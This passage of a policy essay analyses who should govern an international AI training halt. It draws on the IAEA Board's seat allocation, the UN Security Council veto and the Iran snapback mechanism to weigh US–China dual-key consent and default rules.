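Designated states held a majority of the Board's seats until 1973, although they included the United States, the Soviet Union and India and were hardly a bloc. Since then, designated states have needed support from elected members to pass anything. The share of IAEA members with a seat on the Board has halved, from 38 to 19 percent.

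### The 1956 bargain

Twelve states negotiated the draft Statute in 1956. Egypt, which was not among them, argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Belgium, then a leading uranium producer, said producers had a right to seats because there would be no agency without their uranium. India's delegate warned that if a few industrially advanced countries dominated the Board, they would create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

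India also proposed dividing the world into eight regions, and the negotiators adopted a version close to its list. The regional guarantee gave India a designated seat on the first Board, along with Brazil, South Africa, Australia and Japan. This made it easier for countries outside the leading powers to accept reserved seats for technologically advanced states, but it helped only the strongest state in each region.

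African states without a designated seat did badly in the elections. The draft had grouped Africa with the Middle East, and in 1957 Egypt won an elected seat but Morocco did not. In 1961 the General Conference approved two more elected seats to improve the region's representation, but elected no African state at the same session. As a stopgap, the United Kingdom proposed that two African states take part in the Board's work without a vote. Some members called this "second-class membership", but Ghana and Tunisia accepted and took their places in 1962.

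China got its seat much more easily. By 1984, members had failed for seven years to agree on adding elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. When China joined the agency that year, the Board recommended "unanimously and even without any discussion" that the number of "most advanced" states be raised from nine to ten. China has had a designated seat since 1984, although the amendment took effect only in 1990.

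No state had to give up its seat for China, and each existing member's share of the votes fell only from 2.94 to 2.86 percent. The IMF has found it far harder to give China more votes, because the United States would lose its veto in a real redistribution.

### Who counts as most advanced

The Statute does not define "most advanced", so the Board decides which states qualify, and its members include the states whose seats depend on the decision. The Board stated only in 1957 which designated members were among the most advanced overall and which it had chosen for their region. In 1995 a consultative group failed to agree on criteria and endorsed the existing practice of designating members in alphabetical order, which avoids ranking them.

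In Latin America, technical standing does not seem to have been the only consideration. Brazil held the region's designated seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973. This looks more like the two countries taking turns than the regional lead in nuclear technology changing hands twice.

Several governments tried to make the test measurable. In 1969 Belgium proposed separate categories of seats for installed nuclear power capacity, for work on the fuel cycle and for wider contributions to nuclear technology. In 1982 Spain suggested giving designated seats to the states with the most generating capacity, using figures the agency had verified. Neither proposal succeeded. In 1988 a working group compared six ways of dividing the seats, including by population, research capability and financial contribution, and concluded that it was futile to adopt any single factor.

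Combining several factors requires weights. Three experts, Aamodt, Binner and Böhm, proposed some in 1989, building on guidelines from the 1970s. Each country would get a mark out of 7 under each of seven headings, and each mark would be multiplied by a weight.

| Heading | Weight |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power and industrial capability | 7 |
| Fuel cycle | 7 |
| Safety and radiation protection | 5 |
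| Research | 5 |
| International collaboration | 3 |
| Other applications, such as medicine | 3 |
| Natural uranium production | 1 |

Uranium production can contribute only 7 of the maximum 217 points, yet the production of source materials is the one activity that Article VI names. A uranium exporter such as Niger would have had good reason to object. The experts also advised treating countries with similar scores as equal, so the scheme could not have settled a close contest.

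From 1995 to 1997 another expert group compiled a long list of indicators, which appears in the IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1997). The indicators included quantities, such as the number of power reactors, and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country had an independent regulator. The group marked a few as difficult to measure, including a state's commitment to nuclear disarmament. The Board's chairman reported "a fair measure of support" for the criteria and indicators but no agreement on their weights. He doubted that agreement was necessary or perhaps even possible, and proposed using the list as guidelines. His proposal was part of a failed package that would also have enlarged the Board.

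A list of indicators without weights barely limits the Board's choice, because the Board can justify most plausible candidates by stressing the indicators on which they do well. Governments also sometimes began with particular candidates in mind. One idea in 1995 was to add two "most advanced" seats, with a gentlemen's agreement that South Korea and Ukraine would fill them. The drafters of the original IMF formula had likewise worked backward from shares already agreed.

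### How South Africa lost its seat

South Africa held the designated seat for its region from 1957. In September 1976 the General Conference asked the Board to review that designation, on the grounds that the apartheid government could not represent Africa and did not cooperate with the rest of the continent on nuclear energy. The resolution, included in the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), contains no argument that another African state was more advanced.

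South Africa replied in the IAEA's *A Communication from the Delegate of South Africa* (1976) that the Board could consider only nuclear technology, uranium production and geography. South Africa had a strong case on the wording of Article VI, but Egypt replaced it on the Board. Zaire's delegate welcomed the change at the General Conference in September 1977, according to the IAEA's *Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1978). Egypt gave up its elected seat, and members elected Senegal to fill it.

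Political considerations therefore outweighed technological ones in at least one case, though an extreme one. South Africa returned to the Board after apartheid ended. Its governor, Abdul Samad Minty, said he was appointed to the Board in 1995, and MyPressportal's *South Africa successfully concludes its term as Chair* (2017) described the country as a designated member. The technical test still matters, since a commentary on the Africa Energy Portal warned that South Africa could lose the seat to Egypt once Egypt's planned reactors were running.

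The dispute continued in 1979, when the General Conference debated refusing to accept South Africa's delegates at all. According to an IAEA record, Pakistan's delegate rejected the idea of accepting them to keep South Africa bound by its obligations as a member, which he called giving in to blackmail. South Africa was secretly developing nuclear weapons at the time.

The parties to an AI halt could face the same choice if most of them found a frontier state's government intolerable. Removing that state from the board might be justified, but the state would still have its chips and less reason to obey the halt. Drafters could reduce this risk by allowing removal only after inspectors had found a breach of the halt.

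### The enlargement still waiting to take effect

In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment expanding the Board to 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected. It is still not in force because two thirds of the agency's members must accept it, and by 2025 only 68 of the required 120 had. The required number rises as states join the agency, and was 96 in 2007. Since 2017 about one state a year has accepted. At this pace the amendment would take another half century to enter into force, even if membership stopped growing.

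The Board and the General Conference must also approve, each by a 90 percent vote, a list that assigns every member to a region. They have not adopted one. Arab states objected to placing Israel in the Middle East and South Asia, and existing regional groups have no duty to admit anyone. Kazakhstan tried to join a group for more than 30 years, and the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 General Conference. Twelve members still belong to no region and cannot stand for election.

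The IMF's quota increase has been delayed because one state with a veto has not consented. No state can veto the IAEA amendment, but too few governments have got around to accepting it. A halt treaty could avoid the need for each government's separate acceptance by putting the composition of its board in an annex that the parties can change by vote. Any list of regions would be at least as sensitive over Taiwan as the IAEA's has been over Israel.

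### What an AI board could look like

Not all proposals for an "IAEA for AI" cover who would govern it. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, discusses how such an agency might verify agreements, set standards and help in emergencies, but not who would sit on its board. Belfield sets out five phases for building an International AI Agency, from testing models to auditing data centres, but none covers choosing a board. MIRI's draft, by contrast, puts the United States and China on its council.

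The IAEA's experience is more useful for choosing a board's members than for deciding whether to lift a halt. Its Board oversees inspections and can report violations to the UN Security Council, but it has never had to decide whether states may resume work on a technology they had all agreed to stop.

The expert group's seven headings are a reasonable starting point for AI criteria. The equivalents in this table are suggestions and do not come from any draft treaty.

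| IAEA heading | Possible AI equivalent | How to assess it |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | Compute in monitored facilities | Count |
| Source materials and fuel cycle | Design and manufacture of chips and chipmaking machines | Count, by output |
| Radiation protection and safety | An independent AI regulator and incident reporting | Yes or no |
| Research and development | Research on AI safety and verification | Count, with disputes over quality |
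| Applications | Use of permitted AI in medicine, science and industry | Hard to measure |
| International collaboration | Inspectors, training and money for the agency | Count |
| Safeguards and non-proliferation | Compliance with the halt | Inspectors' findings |

The IAEA's experts disagreed about whether to include the last heading. The Philippines had wanted to go further and admit only states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or a comparable regime. In a halt, compliance should probably be a condition of holding a seat, so that a state could not offset cheating with a high score under another heading.

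The table leaves out the ability to train frontier models. Carlito Aleta of the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute left the ability to make nuclear weapons out of the criteria he drafted for the 1995 talks because the IAEA's purpose was peaceful. Parties to a halt would likewise not want to reward progress in the activity they had banned. Frontier states would still score well on chips and research.

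The United States and China would probably qualify however the criteria were weighted, or nearly so, but the other seats would depend on the weights. Giving more weight to the supply chain would favour the Netherlands, home of ASML, as well as South Korea, Japan and, if the treaty admitted it, Taiwan. Giving more weight to safety institutions would help the United Kingdom and Singapore, both members of the international network of AI safety institutes that Belfield described in 2024. China was not in the network, so it would object to membership as a criterion.

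If the treaty copied the IAEA's regional guarantee, Latin America's seat might go to Brazil and Africa's to South Africa. The seat for the Middle East and South Asia would be harder to assign, because the region includes both India and the United Arab Emirates. In a made-up example, the Emirates score 6 out of 7 for compute and 3 for research, while India scores 3 and 6. With a weight of 7 on compute and 5 on research, the Emirates win by 57 points to 51. Swapping the weights makes India the winner by the same margin.

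India could also win under the original weights, by 58 to 57, if it bought enough chips to raise its compute mark from 3 to 4. Designated seats therefore limit the incentive to buy chips to states competing for the last places, and the United States and China would gain nothing by buying more.

### What a seat gives that a weighted vote does not

Board seats can be given for contributions that a count of chips would leave out. The Netherlands has few AI chips, so it would have almost no votes in a system weighted by compute, even though advanced chipmaking depends on Dutch machines. On a board, it could have an equal vote with the United States.

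Before a vote, board members can also question inspectors, propose changes and bargain over the wording. States whose seats are renewed every year can build up expertise that elected members lose when their terms end. Taking part in these discussions has some value even without a vote, which may be why Ghana and Tunisia accepted their places in 1962. For a halt, it could matter most when the board decides which proposals to raise the compute ceiling go forward.

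But a seat with one vote gives a large state very little control. If 35 members vote at random under a simple majority, each has about a 14 percent chance of casting the deciding vote. In the five-party example, with votes weighted by compute and an 80 percent threshold, the United States has an 81 percent chance of doing so, and it also has a veto.

A two-thirds threshold would protect the designated states as a group. On a board like the IAEA's, a proposal would need 24 of the 35 votes, so the 22 elected members could not pass it by themselves. Belgium argued in 1985 that no reform of the IAEA Board could succeed unless it preserved a "blocking third". But the threshold would not protect individual states, because the elected members and any two designated ones could lift a halt even if both the United States and China voted against it.

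Neither country would likely accept that for the resumption decision. A board like this seems better suited to supervising inspections, judging safety evidence and preparing proposals, with a different rule for the final vote.

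## Great-power vetoes and joint United States–China consent

Under dual-key consent, the halt would stay in place unless both the United States and China agreed to lift it, so other states could not outvote either one. The closest precedent is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision that the other fourteen members support.

### Why five states have a veto

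The Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed on the veto rule at Yalta in February 1945, and it became Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. China and France received the same right. The veto applies to substantive but not procedural matters.

*Living with the Veto* (Security Council Report, 2026) links the great-power veto to the failure of the League of Nations. Any member of the League's Council could block action, which led to gridlock, and the United States never joined. Limiting the veto to the great powers was meant to avoid that gridlock and keep the United States in the new organization. The great powers also wanted a veto because the Security Council can order enforcement action, and they did not want other states to commit their armed forces for them.

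Smaller states objected to the veto at the San Francisco conference, where governments negotiated the Charter later that year, but the veto stayed. Some argued that it violated the equality of sovereign states, or that naming permanent members would stop the UN from adapting as power shifted. Tom Connally, a US senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his copy of the draft.

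Connally's threat was credible because delegates remembered that the United States had never joined the League of Nations. An American or Chinese negotiator could make the same threat over an AI halt on stronger grounds, since if either country stayed out, a frontier AI state would remain free to train models.

### How the five have used it

From the UN's founding to the end of 2025, the permanent members cast 320 vetoes on 264 draft resolutions and amendments.

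| Permanent member | Vetoes | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 155 | 37 of its Cold War vetoes blocked applications for UN membership |
| United States | 94 | None before 1970; since then mostly over Israel |
| United Kingdom | 30 | None since 1989 |
| China | 21 | 15 since 2007, all of them together with Russia |
| France | 18 | None since 1989 |

The column adds up to 318 because two vetoes came in private meetings whose official summaries do not identify who cast them.

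At the UN, whichever power was losing votes used the veto most. Until the mid-1960s the membership leaned toward the West, and the Soviet Union vetoed frequently while the United States never did. Decolonisation then changed the membership, and since 1970 the United States has cast more vetoes than any other country. A government negotiating a halt can't know whether it will want to lift the halt in 20 years or which side will have more allies then, so both Washington and Beijing would have reason to insist on a veto now.

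The number of vetoes also varies with relations among the great powers. Vetoes stopped only ten drafts in the 1990s, the fewest in any decade, but 37 from 2015 to 2024. These counts leave out the "pocket veto", where the threat of a veto is enough to keep a draft from reaching a vote. Security Council Report notes that such threats helped prevent meaningful action over atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan.

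Attempts to restrain the veto have achieved little. The Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar counted 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990, and compliance since 1960 has been extremely rare. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate each veto, normally within ten working days. The permanent members have chosen to explain their vetoes every time, but they continue to cast them.

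An abstention rule would make even less sense for lifting a halt. The United States and China would both have a large stake in every such decision, so the rule would exclude the two states whose consent it was supposed to secure.

### A council of two

MIRI's draft agreement, the fullest AI proposal, concentrates authority in fewer countries than the Security Council does. Scher and colleagues give the final say to an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. It can admit others, but MIRI says its members would be "initially and perhaps ultimately" those two.

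The Council acts by consensus, so nothing changes if the United States and China disagree. It appoints the Director-General of a technical body, which handles most of the detail. This body can change the training thresholds or exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical AI, even for runs above the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Each Council member can veto these decisions.

A veto is a weaker safeguard than a consent requirement. If the technical body raised the ceiling to 10²⁶ FLOP and neither the United States nor China objected, most of the halt would end without either government having voted for it. A stricter treaty would require written consent from both governments to loosen any limit, and would treat silence as agreement only when tightening one.

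The Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. This lets the technical body respond to a sudden advance in algorithms, though either state can restore the old threshold by withholding approval. The draft does not limit this power to tightening thresholds. A large enough cluster could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a day, so loosening a threshold could do permanent damage even if the change later lapsed.

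The two states also control individual training runs. Any run above 10²² FLOP in any member state needs written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse or demand changes. A run of that size takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so a university in Brazil might need approval from both governments to train a fairly modest model.

The Council can invite other states to join its debates and can show them sensitive information, but they get no vote. This resembles the places that Ghana and Tunisia accepted on the IAEA Board in 1962, except that the Council chooses whom to invite. All parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees. The United States and China could therefore lift the halt over the objections of every other member.

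The Security Council's five permanent members cannot pass a resolution on their own. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, so even when all five agree, they need votes from at least four elected members.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in making AI systems pursue intended goals, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to build advanced AI. They put these conditions in their discussion rather than in the articles of the agreement, so the conditions would not bind the Council. Writing them into the treaty would at least oblige the two governments to explain publicly why they thought the conditions had been met.

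### An earlier draft without a veto

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a different design: a 15-member Executive Council in which each member has one vote. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats, and elected states hold the other ten.

| Decision | Earlier draft | MIRI's November 2025 draft |
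|---|---|---|
| Change a training threshold | Majority of the Council | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes |
| Exempt activities, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Two thirds of the Council | Technical body, unless the United States or China vetoes |
| Approve a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency; no reply within 30 days counts as approval, unless it extends the deadline | American and Chinese inspectors, in writing |
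| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Majority of the Council | United States and China together |
| Amend the agreement | Every party | United States and China together |

The ten elected members make up exactly two thirds of the earlier Council, so they could exempt an activity from the ceiling even if all five permanent members voted against it. Changing the ceiling itself would be easier, because that requires a majority of members present and voting. Only ten need to attend, so six votes could be enough.

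Every party must accept a formal amendment, although silence for 90 days counts as acceptance if the Council recommends the change. One small state could therefore block formal repeal of the halt but could not stop six Council members from raising the ceiling. The United States and China would be unlikely to sign on these terms.

The earlier draft has the better rule for inspections. Under MIRI's version, the United States or China could block an inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues partly compensate by having each country run its own verification, with help from its intelligence services, and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with both countries. But intelligence services may not be able to tell what chips inside a building are doing.

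It would be safer to require consent from both the United States and China only for loosening the halt. Either state could then order an inspection of the other without a vote, up to an annual limit. This automatic right would avoid the weakness of the UN Charter's abstention rule, which depends on a powerful state agreeing not to vote.

### The case for requiring both

The main argument for requiring joint United States–China consent is that neither state would join an agreement without it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Each government therefore needs the other in the agreement, and neither is likely to let third countries decide when its rival may resume. The great powers similarly argued in 1945 that nobody could expect them to act on security decisions they had not agreed to.

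The rule also avoids many problems of weighted votes. Nobody has to count chips or decide which country they belong to, and a state cannot gain a veto by buying more chips. In the five-party example, a threshold of 88 percent has the same effect as dual-key consent, but only while the shares of compute stay roughly the same.

Scher and colleagues chose a small council because the agreement is easier to adjust when fewer states have to consent. A small council also leaves the decision to the states best able to break the halt. Neither the United States nor China would have to keep obeying a rule that others had changed against its wishes.

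Approval by both rivals is also better evidence that resumption is safe than approval by either alone. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each government has a 20 percent chance of judging resumption safe when it is dangerous, and the same chance of judging it dangerous when it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both approve a dangerous resumption is 4 percent. But at least one of them would refuse a safe resumption 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for one government deciding alone.

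The American and Chinese governments' mistakes would probably not be independent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. This makes it more plausible that the two governments could agree on the evidence. But if both relied on the same flawed tests, they could both approve a dangerous decision.

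### Deadlock

The Security Council's record gives good reason to expect deadlock, some of it over disputes that have little to do with AI. The Soviet Union blocked new UN members largely because it feared they would enlarge the pro-Western majority. The United States or China could likewise refuse to adjust the halt because of a dispute over trade or territory.

A veto also gives its holder bargaining power. China might agree to lift the halt, or to tighten it, only if the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports. The Carnegie Endowment opposes any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, and regards a grand bargain to end AI competition between the two countries as neither realistic nor desirable. But a treaty that required China's consent would let Beijing ask for chip concessions every time a threshold needed changing.

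Deadlock is dangerous even for people who want the halt to last, because it can prevent the ceiling on computation from being lowered. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the agreement's restrictions on research failed and that trend continued, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would, after about 4.2 years, match what now takes 10²⁶. One state that blocked a lower ceiling for that long could therefore allow a hundredfold increase in the effective computation of a permitted run.

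If the United States or China cannot get the other's consent, it may also leave the treaty. MIRI's draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. It is hard to imagine either country doing this because a treaty required it. The remaining members could respond with sanctions or, as a last resort, military action, but attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous.

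The possibility of withdrawal gives each state a reason to compromise, since a state that blocks every change risks losing the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips. These would make leaving less attractive, but they would also make a veto more valuable, because a frustrated government would have no alternative to the agreement.

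### Collusion against everyone else

Rivals can act together to protect a privilege they share. In 2012, Costa Rica, Jordan, Liechtenstein, Singapore and Switzerland proposed that permanent members of the Security Council should explain their vetoes and refrain from using them to block action against atrocities. The five states withdrew the draft, partly because the permanent members strongly opposed it. France and the United Kingdom have since supported voluntary restraint in such cases, but both have kept the veto, which neither has used for more than 35 years.

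Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would share advantages beyond their voting privilege. They could approve each other's medium-sized training runs and refuse everyone else's. They could also exempt their own developers from the ceiling, or lift the halt once both were ready to benefit. The technical body would send both governments whatever it learned about other countries' training, including some commercially valuable information.

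Competition between the United States and China makes outright collusion less likely, since each would worry about the other gaining more, but they would still share an interest in keeping new competitors out. A treaty could reduce this risk by requiring that any new ceiling apply to every party on the same day and that the technical body publish each refusal with its reasons. These rules would prevent favouritism, but the two countries could still jointly decide to resume too early.

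### Keys that outlast the balance of power

A veto given to named states is hard to remove. Changing the UN Charter requires ratification by two thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so each of the five can block any change to its own position. The objection raised at San Francisco, that the world would change, has lasted for 80 years because the list of permanent members still reflects 1945.

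The government that holds a named seat can change, too. Russia took over the Soviet Union's Security Council seat, and the government in Taiwan held China's until 1971. A halt agreement would need to specify who can give a state's consent if the state breaks up or two governments claim to represent it. Otherwise the parties might have to settle that dispute while deciding whether to lift the halt.

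### When a third state reaches the frontier

Suppose that ten years into a halt, the European Union could train frontier models as quickly as the United States or China. Its cooperation would then be as necessary as theirs. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt covering only the two current leaders would fail within perhaps a couple of years, as the next closest developer caught up. The European Union could use this argument to ask for its own veto.

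The table compares three rules, assuming that each party votes yes or no at random.

| Who must agree to lift the halt | Chance of agreement (percent) | Can the others outvote the United States or China? |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 25 | No |
| United States, China and European Union | 12.5 | No |
| Any two of the three | 50 | Yes |

A third key would make the halt harder to lift, but the two current holders still could not be outvoted. If the European Union always voted with the United States, its key would change nothing, because the United States can already block by itself. If the European Union voted independently, it would take some control from both holders. The current holders would therefore find it easiest to admit a state whose vote they expected never to matter.

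Letting any two of the United States, China and the European Union lift the halt would reduce deadlock, but China would almost certainly refuse because the other two could act without it. Giving the European Union a right to delay might be easier to accept. It could hold up resumption for six months while its experts examined the evidence, much as European members of Intelsat could once delay some decisions for 60 days.

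The treaty could instead automatically give a key to any state that passed a certain share of the world's compute, but that would bring back the incentive to buy chips. A fixed term seems better. If all the keys expired after ten years unless the parties agreed on a new list, the current holders could not keep theirs just by refusing to negotiate, though they might refuse to sign a treaty with that provision.

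Refusing the newcomer also carries risks. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built them too. The treaty survived, but Scher and colleagues argue that even one such case would defeat a halt, because a single superintelligent system built anywhere would threaten everyone. Their draft would allow members to use sanctions, sabotage or military strikes against a state that tried to build one. This might work against a small country, but a third frontier state would probably be rich and well armed, and offering it a key would be much safer than trying to disable its data centres.

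### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI risks but have not publicly discussed a joint veto. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Expectations were low, and one person quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) thought a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

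When Xi visited the United States in late September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), to speed up work on military crisis communications.

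*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' statements. They describe the same dialogue and channel in almost identical words, but the Chinese version calls the subject "AI" throughout. The difference is harmless in a press release, but the two governments would need a single text for a halt agreement, because its definition of a prohibited system would determine what each side may build.

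Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted the agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia (Lawder and Chiacu, Reuters, same title, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

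These steps resemble the beginning of the path that Scher and colleagues describe. That path starts with a joint declaration on acceptable uses of AI, then adds secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and only later moves to negotiations over limits on training. An incident channel could help two suspicious governments tell an accident from an attack, but it does not require either to get the other's permission before training a model.

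American analysts disagree about how far the talks should go. The Carnegie Endowment wants a conversation in which both sides accept that the most extreme risks are real, which it considers possible now that China is investing more in AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour a modest exchange of technical practices, without a negotiated deal or any discussion of export controls. They also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Dual-key consent would require much more than the exchange they propose, since each government would have to give the other a legal right to block its most advanced AI training.

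## What a veto does under different defaults: the reverse veto and snapback

If the United States and China each had a veto over an AI halt, the treaty's default would determine whether the veto protected the halt or training. A failed vote leaves the default in place, so either government could keep it by vetoing a change, but neither could change it alone.

### Four designs

One veto-holder can prolong a halt that stands until the parties lift it, and can end one that expires unless they renew it.

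Once the parties agree to resume training, they face the same choice of default again. If permission to train stands until they revoke it, one veto-holder can keep training legal even after every other party has decided it is dangerous. If permission instead lapses after a complaint unless the parties reaffirm it, one veto-holder with the right to complain can stop training by filing a complaint and vetoing the reaffirmation.

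The last column of the table supposes that the United States wants training, China wants a halt, and each has a veto.

| Design | What one veto-holder can force alone | Result of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Halt stands until lifted | The halt continues | Halt |
| Halt lapses unless renewed | The halt ends on the renewal date | Training |
| Permission stands until revoked | Training continues | Training |
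| Permission lapses on complaint unless reaffirmed | Training stops | Halt, once China complains |

The default matters more as votes accumulate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the parties vote every five years for 20 years. At each vote, each of two governments has a 90 percent chance of wanting the halt to continue, independently of the other and of earlier votes. If the halt stands until lifted, it ends only when both want to lift it at the same vote, which has a 1 percent chance each time. It therefore has a 0.99⁴, or 96 percent, chance of surviving all four votes. If the halt lapses unless renewed, both must support it every time, and its chance of surviving falls to 0.81⁴, or 43 percent.

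Governments usually keep their positions from one vote to the next, which would narrow the gap. If neither government ever changed its position, the probabilities would be 99 and 81 percent.

### The reverse veto and the sanctions on Iraq

A Security Council resolution with no end date generally stays in force until the Council adopts another resolution to end it, and any permanent member can veto that second resolution. The legal scholar David Caron criticised this power in 1993 and called it the reverse veto. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) takes up his argument.

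The United States used the reverse veto to keep the Council from easing the sanctions on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush and the British prime minister, John Major, said the sanctions should stay until Saddam Hussein lost power, although no Council resolution demanded his removal. Both governments softened that position in 1993. After a measure passes, a state with a reverse veto can therefore add conditions for ending it that the other states had not accepted when they voted for it.

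The war resolutions also stayed in force, and the United States cited them as legal grounds for invading Iraq in 2003. Galbraith notes that members who foresee this difficulty may hesitate to pass a resolution. A government might likewise refuse to join an AI halt if it feared that a rival would never let the halt end.

Caron's remedy was to include in each resolution a separate voting rule for ending the measure it imposed. A supermajority of the Council could then end the measure even if a permanent member objected, which would give the non-permanent members more influence. In a halt treaty, such a rule would let other states lift the halt over the objection of the United States or China, and neither is likely to accept that.

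Many supporters of a halt would also see the reverse veto as an advantage. Caron's criticism is strongest when a measure does serious harm while it lasts and is fairly safe to end. Ending a halt too early, however, could be a worse mistake than keeping it too long.

A time limit, or sunset clause, is another remedy. In 2001, for example, the Council limited certain sanctions on Liberia to one year. A time limit removes the reverse veto, but it lets any permanent member end the measure by blocking renewal.

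### Resolution 2231, paragraph by paragraph

In the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Russia or China could have vetoed new UN sanctions if Iran broke those limits, so the negotiators found a way to restore the old ones without leaving their return open to a veto. The Security Council included this procedure, known as snapback, in Resolution 2231. *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (United Nations, 2015) reproduces the text.

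Paragraph 7 ended the earlier sanctions resolutions once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken certain agreed steps. Under paragraphs 8 and 9, the arrangement, including the snapback procedure, would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal's adoption day, unless the sanctions had already returned.

Paragraph 10 encouraged the participants to settle disputes through the deal's own process, which could take up to 35 days.

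Paragraph 11 let any "JCPOA participant State" start a snapback if it believed another participant was guilty of "significant non-performance". Seven states qualified: China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and, in theory, Iran. The European Union was a participant but not a state, so it apparently had no such right. Once a state notified the Council, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If no member submitted a draft within ten days, the Council's president had to submit one.

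Under paragraph 12, six earlier sanctions resolutions would by default apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council adopted the resolution. A permanent member that wanted sanctions back could therefore notify the Council and veto the continued relief, and a permanent member that wanted to protect Iran could not use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning.

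Germany could also notify the Council but had no veto, so it would have depended on a permanent member vetoing the draft or on the draft getting fewer than nine votes.

Under paragraph 13, the notifying state could stop the process by reporting that the problem was resolved, so the parties could also use the 30 days to bargain. It also recorded Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop honouring the deal. Paragraphs 14 and 15 protected contracts that companies had signed before the sanctions returned, provided the contracts complied with the deal and the resolutions.

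Paragraph 16 used the opposite default. The deal's Joint Commission made recommendations on proposed nuclear projects with Iran, and each took effect unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days. A permanent member could therefore protect a recommendation by vetoing its rejection. The negotiators chose a default separately for each decision, and the drafters of a halt could do the same.

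### Why giving this power to single states was new

Galbraith calls this procedure a trigger termination, a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. The clause specifies who can act, what standard they must apply, and how long the change takes. Under Resolution 2231, any participating state could act if it believed there had been significant non-performance, and the change took 30 days.

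A few earlier resolutions had given a similar power to the UN Secretary-General, but with much narrower tests. Some sanctions on the Taliban were to end when the Secretary-General reported that the group had handed over Osama bin Laden. In another case, sanctions were to end after a report that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace accords. Resolution 2231 appears to be the first to give the power to individual states, and the test was what the state itself believed.

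Resolution 2231 let one state overrule a majority, which was nearly the reverse of Caron's proposal to let a large majority overrule one powerful state.

Galbraith considers the clause lawful, "though with little room to spare", because the standard partly protects against arbitrary use. The low threshold seemed worth accepting to secure the Iran deal, but Galbraith advises higher ones in most future cases. The Council could, for example, require two permanent members or a majority of its members to act together. Under paragraph 27, the deal's provisions should not set a precedent for other states, but Galbraith expected the clause to serve as a model anyway.

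### The failed attempt of 2020

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and tried to use the snapback in August 2020. Other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because they no longer considered the United States a participant, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Paragraph 10 listed the United States by name among the participants, but no paragraph specified whether a state kept its rights after leaving.

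A halt treaty would need to answer that question in advance. It should also settle whether a state that has broken the agreement can complain about another state. Otherwise the parties would be arguing over who may complain while training continued.

### The return of sanctions in 2025

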